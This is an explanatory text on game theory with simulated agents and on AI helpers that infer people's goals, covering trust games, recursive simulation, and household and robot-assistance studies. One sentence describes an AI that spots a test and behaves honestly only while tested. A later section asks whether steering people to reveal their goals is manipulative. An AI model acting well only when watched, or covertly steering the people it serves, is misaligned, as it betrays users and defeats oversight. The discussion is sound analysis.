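Simulation in these models is free, but in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. In their main example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If Bobble cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, it takes both the savings and the profit, $150,000 in total. Alice can't trust Bobble, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

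Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to test it in advance, at a cost of $7,000. If she always tested it, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she could save money by not testing. The new cooperative equilibrium is therefore mixed, with Alice testing five times in six and otherwise trusting Bobble blindly, and Bobble defecting 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. Another equilibrium remains, in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away without testing.

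The 7 per cent comes from Alice's choice between testing and trusting blindly. Testing saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so it is worth exactly $7,000 on average if Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice would still test five times in six. A cheaper test therefore makes Bobble behave more honestly without making Alice test more often.

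Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games like this one. But when the players' interests are exactly opposed, simulation benefits only the simulator. It can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

Sometimes the ability to simulate hurts the simulator. In another of their games, the row player can simulate the column player.

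| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with left whatever the row player does. The row player therefore chooses down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the row player always simulates, the column player in effect moves first. It can choose right, knowing that the row player will see this and respond with up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2.

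The analysis assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the simulated agent either can't tell it is being simulated or can't act on that knowledge. An AI that recognised Alice's test could cooperate during the test and take her money afterwards.

### Simulating both agents together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a device that simulates both agents playing the game and shows them the result before they play for real. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such simulation doesn't lead to cooperation. Agents that have just watched a simulation know that they are in the real game, so nothing they do can influence a later choice, and they defect. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

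The answer changes if the simulated agents also have the device, as do the agents they simulate, and so on. To prevent an endless chain, the device refuses each request with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. An agent that has watched a series of simulations can't tell whether it is real or part of a simulation that others are watching.

Suppose both agents follow a *grim trigger* strategy, cooperating unless any simulation they have seen contains a defection. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1 per cent chance of being real. If it is real and defects, it gets 4 points. In the other 99 per cent of cases, it is simulated, so the agents above it see the defection and the real agents end up with 1 point each. Defecting is therefore worth 1.03 points on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

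Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Results about repeated games therefore also apply to it, including undesirable ones. For example, one agent could use grim trigger to force the other to accept an unfair arrangement, such as being defected against whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

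Errors could be a serious problem here too. If each simulated agent defected by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the real agents would see a history without defections only about 34 per cent of the time, and under grim trigger they would defect the rest of the time. A more forgiving strategy could tolerate some mistakes, as it could in a repeated game.

### More than two players

With three players, Oesterheld's program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would simulate two more. With ε = 0.05, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the tenth layer would average more than 600. The process is certain to end only if ε is at least 0.5. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent would avoid this growth, but it can leave the program unable to tell who started a conflict.

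*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example of a three-player game in which everyone gets 6 if all cooperate. If player 2 defects, it gets 11 when nobody reacts, 8 when player 1 fines it, and 5 when player 3 also stops cooperating. Player 2 is therefore deterred only if both of the others respond. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 started the conflict or is punishing player 2, so it doesn't know whom to fine.

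Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many earlier rounds to simulate. It then passes the others a shortened version of the sequence, which makes them act as if they were in an earlier round. Because the rounds line up, every program can detect which one defected first, and the simulations are certain to end.

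With shared randomness, the programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could hold it to. Without it, programs based on simulation can't support every outcome that is possible when programs check each other's text. They can still support all of those outcomes in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action, as in the example with fines. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes are possible in general.

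Shared randomness helps much less with copying errors. Suppose two copies of Oesterheld's program, with ε and η both at 0.05, use shared random numbers to stop at the same depth, but their errors remain independent. Both cooperate about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when they stop independently.

### Source code compared with behaviour

An agent that has another's source code can test how the other would act in situations that have never arisen. For example, it could tell a tit-for-tat player from an unconditional cooperator by running each against a simulated defector.

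An observer that sees only an agent's behaviour has to build a model of the agent from it, and that model may be wrong about the agent's goal, beliefs, habits or depth of reasoning. Oesterheld's proof doesn't cover this case. The calculation with η gives some idea of the effect of such errors, but a model learned from behaviour is likely to have systematic ones. The observer does at least see real choices, whereas an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

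Having the code doesn't guarantee an exact simulation either. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a language model's output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings. Someone who had the model but not the prompt would simulate a different agent. Proofs are even harder to obtain, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer simulation.

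Agents that can't read each other's code can still use tit-for-tat if they meet repeatedly. Each agent then copies the other's choice from a real round instead of a simulated one. But the agents bear the losses from every defection while they learn about each other.

Even an exact simulation predicts only what the other agent will do in the situation simulated. If the customer could run the seller's pricing program, she would know what it would charge her. The seller could run a perfect copy of the customer and learn that she would buy a particular coat, without learning whether she wanted it for warmth or as a present. To suggest something better, the seller would still have to infer her goal.

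## Acting on an inferred goal

A helper that is 73 per cent sure of another agent's goal can start helping, wait for more evidence, ask, or act so that the agent's next action reveals more about the goal. The best choice depends on how useful correct help would be and how much damage a mistake would do.

### When to help, wait or ask

Suppose that correct help saves the demonstrator v, wrong help costs it c, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the helper gives a goal probability p, helping with that goal is worth on average

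pv − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p is above c/(v + c). If the harm from a mistake equals the benefit of correct help, the threshold is 0.5. The 60 per cent threshold in the teaching example comes from the same formula, with v = 1 and c = 1.5.

On the three-goal grid, let v be 3 steps and c be 6 steps, so the threshold is 0.67. After the demonstrator's first step north, the probability of A is 0.734, so helping with A is worth 0.734 × 3 − 0.266 × 6, or about 0.6 steps.

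Helping is therefore better than never helping, but waiting could be better still. Suppose the helper watches one more step and then either helps or gives up. By then v has fallen to 2, because less of the task remains, and the threshold has risen to 0.75.

| Next step | Probability of this step | Likeliest goal afterwards | Value of helping with it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.36 | A, 0.95 | 1.63 | Help |
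| East | 0.47 | A, 0.73 | −0.13 | Do nothing |
| South | 0.17 | C, 0.46 | −2.35 | Do nothing |

The helper helps only if the demonstrator steps north, so waiting is worth 0.36 × 1.63, or about 0.59, which is very slightly worse than helping at once. But if the helper may wait one more step after seeing the demonstrator go east, when v will be 1, the value of waiting rises to about 0.70, making it the better choice.

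An error in β matters much more than these small differences. A helper that assumes β = 0.5 is only 53 per cent sure of A, so it waits, while one that assumes β = 3 helps at once, expecting to save 2.9 steps. If the helper assumes β = 1 and the true value is 0.5, it helps because it expects to save the demonstrator 0.60 steps, but its help adds 1.2 steps on average.

The helper could also ask. If the answer is truthful and takes no time, asking is worth 3 steps minus a penalty for the interruption. That beats the 0.70 from waiting if the penalty is less than 2.3 steps. If the exchange takes up a step, v falls to 2 and the penalty has to be less than 1.3.

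Asking a question helps less when the partner's behaviour is already informative. Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied a game in which a seeker and a helper take turns moving one piece through a maze (*Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, 2024). Each knows only its own walls, and only the seeker knows where the treasure is. A stuck seeker might move up and down three times to show that it needs to go up. A helper that had learned to read such movements raised the success rate by about 62 per cent in small mazes and 73 per cent in larger ones, compared with no coordination. Its success rate was within 4 per cent of that with direct communication in small mazes, and within 8 per cent in larger ones. However, the simulated seeker used a consistent code, so its movements were already a kind of message. A question would be more useful with a partner that was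 only doing its task.

### Help that suits several goals

Suppose a box lies in the middle of the grid, and moving it would save the demonstrator one step whichever goal it has. Moving the box is worth 1, more than the 0.60 from helping with A, and carries no risk. If moving the box takes the helper only one step, it can watch the demonstrator's next move in the meantime and then decide whether to help with A.

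The helper in *NOPA* looks for contributions like this. It keeps 20 guesses about the person's goal and predicts what the person would do under each. It then scores every contribution it could make, such as putting a plate on the kitchen table:

value = p × steps saved − helper's own steps − 5 × added disorder

Here p is the share of guesses in which the contribution is needed, "steps saved" is how much sooner the helper could make it than the person could, and "added disorder" is how much further the home would be from its original state. The helper spends the effort and moves the object whether or not its guess is right, so a contribution is worthwhile only if p exceeds the sum of the effort and the added disorder, divided by the steps saved.

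Suppose the helper is 90 per cent sure that the person needs a plate, but can't tell whether it should go on the kitchen table or the coffee table. With invented numbers, and counting the moved plate as one unit of disorder:

| | Put it on the kitchen table | Hand it to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is needed | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Steps saved if it is | 22 | 19 |
| Helper's own steps | 8 | 6 |
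| Penalty for disorder | 5 | 5 |
| Value | −3.1 | 6.1 |

In one recorded task, NOPA's helper stood still until the person picked up a fork at step 8, then went to get a plate. It didn't yet know which table the person was setting, but it didn't have to guess, because handing over the plate would be useful whichever table it was.

The penalty for disorder also gives the helper a reason to put things back when it finds they aren't needed. Without the penalty, the helper was only slightly slower but made 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the home.

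Hedging still requires some inference. Another helper in the study ignored the person's behaviour, drew goals at random, and did whatever was useful for most of them. It sped up the work very little, because few actions are useful for every possible household task.

### Weak help and a changing list of goals

A helper can also reduce the cost of a mistake by making its help easy to override. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, do this in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot adds movements of its own:

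movement = α × robot's action + (1 − α) × person's action

Many earlier systems chose among goals that a designer had listed in advance. Fu and colleagues' system keeps revising its list. It uses a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses as SIPS does. Here each guess, or particle, is a possible goal, and the system works as follows:

1. A large language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as "open the oven". The system merges duplicates and stops when no more than 5 per cent of the proposals are goals that came up only once. It drops those and weights the others by how often the model proposed them.
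2. For each goal, the system works out how the robot would move and compares this with the joystick input. The comparison gives a similarity between −1 for opposite directions and 1 for the same direction. The system multiplies the goal's weight by exp[β(similarity + 1)] and rescales the weights to add up to one.
3. If a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot starts to help with α = 0.1. Otherwise α is 0 and the person has full control.
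4. If the joystick input points away from what the robot would do for every goal, the robot stops helping. The language model takes this into account when it next proposes goals.

Suppose "open the oven" and "pick up the sponge" have equal weights, β is 2, and the joystick input has a similarity of 0.9 with the first and 0.2 with the second. Opening the oven becomes exp(2 × 0.7), or about 4.1, times as likely as picking up the sponge. Its weight rises to just over 0.80, so the robot begins to help. No weight can exceed 0.95, which lets the system recover quickly if the person changes direction. Once the oven is open, the model may propose putting food in it.

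Twelve people tried tabletop tasks with the system, with the joystick alone, and with two other assistants, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER picks one inferred goal and carries it out automatically. With SAPS, participants said their goal aloud, and the assistant blended their input with the actions of a trained robot model.

In two scenes for which the assistants had prepared skills or training, the particle-filter system had a higher success rate than CASPER and SAPS and took less time. It was no faster than the joystick alone and had a similar success rate, but people spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it overall. Participants complained that SAPS resisted their inputs and that CASPER kept interrupting them because it had predicted the wrong goal.

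In a third scene, the system started with no skills for the tasks and learned from how people steered. By the third attempt everyone succeeded, compared with about 67 per cent for SAPS. But people repeated these tasks only with the particle-filter system, so their own practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also put markers on the objects, so the robot did not have to recognise them.

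### Probing for a goal

Instead of waiting for an informative action, a helper can try to bring one about. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, steer people towards *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. They score a state s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

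M(s) = Σ D(P(next action | goal i, s), P(next action | goal j, s))

D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. If D is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, M is 1.13 at the start of the three-goal grid and 2.04 at the square two steps east. From that square, the only efficient step is north if the goal is A, south if it is B and east if it is C.

An informative action can come too late to be useful. Suppose a helper leads the demonstrator to that square, and so learns nothing from the route there. The demonstrator's next step would raise the probability of one goal to 0.79. But this is the third step, so v is down to 1 and the threshold for helping is 0.86, which is still out of reach. Ghose and colleagues' planner therefore looks several turns ahead and weighs what the robot might learn against progress on the task.

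They tested it in a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot work on the same meal, taking turns to act. The meal is one of 30, and only the person knows which. The robot favours actions that suit many recipes. If the meal could be a salad or a stew, it fetches more of the shared ingredients and leaves the next step to the person, who reveals the meal by putting the kale in the bowl or the pan. An average recipe takes 18.7 steps. The table shows how many extra steps the pair needed.

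| How the robot chooses its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, taking past actions into account | 0.70 |
| Largest expected change in its beliefs, plus a reward for helping with the likeliest goal | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The best method first guessed the meal correctly within the first third of the task and made its last wrong guess around the midpoint. It needed both parts of its score. The robot wasted steps on general preparation when it used only the part that favoured suiting many recipes, and it predicted the goal poorly when it used only the part that favoured learning the goal.

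The comparison put Bayesian Delegation, the method for dividing kitchen work between cooks, at a disadvantage. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to a game with turns and no shared sub-tasks, and they limited it to planning two moves ahead, while their own method planned four. Neither partner could wait, so a robot that was unsure of the recipe still had to act. Robots that can wait would probably waste fewer steps.

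Ghose and colleagues also tested probing in hide-and-seek, where the robot tries to catch a hider that follows one of several secret routes. The hider runs when it sees the robot, then returns to its route once the robot is out of sight. The robot lets itself be seen to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes. In four simulated environments, probing caught the hider faster than exploring at random or chasing it. With real robots, probing took 27 steps on average, 39 fewer than random exploration and 24 fewer than chasing.

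In the physical tests of both tasks, one of the researchers played the human. The method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their goal, and it needs a list of possible goals and the ways someone might pursue each. The results show that probing can work when these assumptions hold, but they don't show how often ordinary people would behave as the robot expects.

### Whether probing is manipulative

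People might reasonably object to being steered without their knowledge. The cooking robot doesn't give anyone false information, and most of what it does is useful, but it may leave the person a step it could have done itself, to see what they do. The person then does some of the robot's work and reveals a preference they hadn't decided to share. This matters little if the robot only uses the preference to make the right meal. It would be more serious with something like the shopping assistant, which could use the preference to raise the price.

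If the robot told the cook that it would start with the shared ingredients and watch for a sign of the recipe, the cook would have good reason to give that sign early. But a hider who knew the method could avoid critical decision points or make a misleading turn. One way to judge a test is therefore to ask whether it would still work if the partner knew about it. If it works only in secret, the partner probably has a reason to object, unless both have agreed to a game of outwitting each other.

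Asking "Salad or stew?" would settle the matter faster than several turns of careful fetching, and it would give the person a chance to refuse. But Ghose and colleagues note that questions can become a burden and that answers are often incomplete. Someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether they want it made with milk or water, or what they want on top. A robot could ask about the meal and infer these details from what the person does. Ghose and colleagues left language out of this study to see how much the robot could infer from actions alone, and they suggest combining the two in future work.

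### Watch-And-Help

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier version of the household test, in which Bob watches Alice only once before helping her and can't revise his conclusion about her goal. Each goal had between two and eight conditions. The benchmark had 1,011 training tasks and two sets of 100 test tasks, with a limit of 250 steps per task.

On the first test set, 85 per cent of the goal conditions Bob named were right, and he found 96 per cent of the true ones. When he saw only the final state of Alice's apartment, these figures fell to 79 and 75 per cent, so watching her act gave him information that the final state did not.

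The second set combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, that Bob had not seen together in training. On this set, the figures were only 68 and 64 per cent. Bob made the work 21 per cent faster on average, but the share of tasks finished in time fell from 95.4 per cent when Alice worked alone to 88.6 per cent with his help. A helper can save time overall and still cause some tasks to fail.

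Puig and colleagues concluded that a helper should keep revising its inference while it works, as the online version of Watch-And-Help requires. *NOPA* reports that a helper that knew the true goal achieved a 129 per cent speed-up in that version. MindZero's small model later achieved 19.1 per cent, although different test conditions may explain some of the gap. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, still describes Watch-And-Help as an important benchmark because it tests understanding through collaboration.

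### Signs that help is going wrong

The clearest sign of a wrong inference is that the partners undo each other's work. When Puig and colleagues gave Bob a random goal, he and Alice conflicted in 40 per cent of all tasks and 65 per cent of those that involved putting away groceries or setting out a meal.

Bob could have learned from these conflicts. Suppose a helper is 70 per cent sure that a plate belongs on the coffee table and puts it there, and the person moves it to the kitchen table. If the person would do this 90 per cent of the time when setting the kitchen table and 2 per cent otherwise, the probability that the plate belongs on the kitchen table rises from 30 to 95 per cent. The helper should also avoid treating its own work as evidence of what the person wants. NOPA's network proposes goals from what has changed in the apartment, including anything the helper has moved, but the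 system then checks those goals against the person's actions.

Late help is harder to notice than help toward the wrong goal, because the helper has inferred the goal correctly. When two agents are setting a table, for example, the helper may bring a fork after the person has laid the last one, or stand in the way while it decides what to do. Comparing how long the task takes with and without the helper will reveal this problem, which the accuracy of the final inference doesn't measure.

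People may also start working around a bad helper. The preprint of the same study, *Watch-And-Help* (2020), describes 90 trials in which 12 people took Alice's place. When Bob had a random goal, people realised he might be working against them and did the other parts of the task first, while the simulated Alice kept competing with him over the same objects. People therefore finished more tasks with this Bob than she did. A high success rate may reflect the person's patience more than the quality of the help.

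A helper can also fail because of its planning or movements, rather than its inference. One version of Bob usually picked up the right object but couldn't put it in the right place, and did no better than a Bob that acted at random. The random Bob sometimes sped things up by opening cupboards, which let Alice see what was inside. To find the cause of a failure, researchers can run the same helper with the true goal, the inferred goal and a random one. If it does badly even with the true goal, the problem is its planning or movements. If it does no better with the inferred goal than with a random one, the inference isn't helping.
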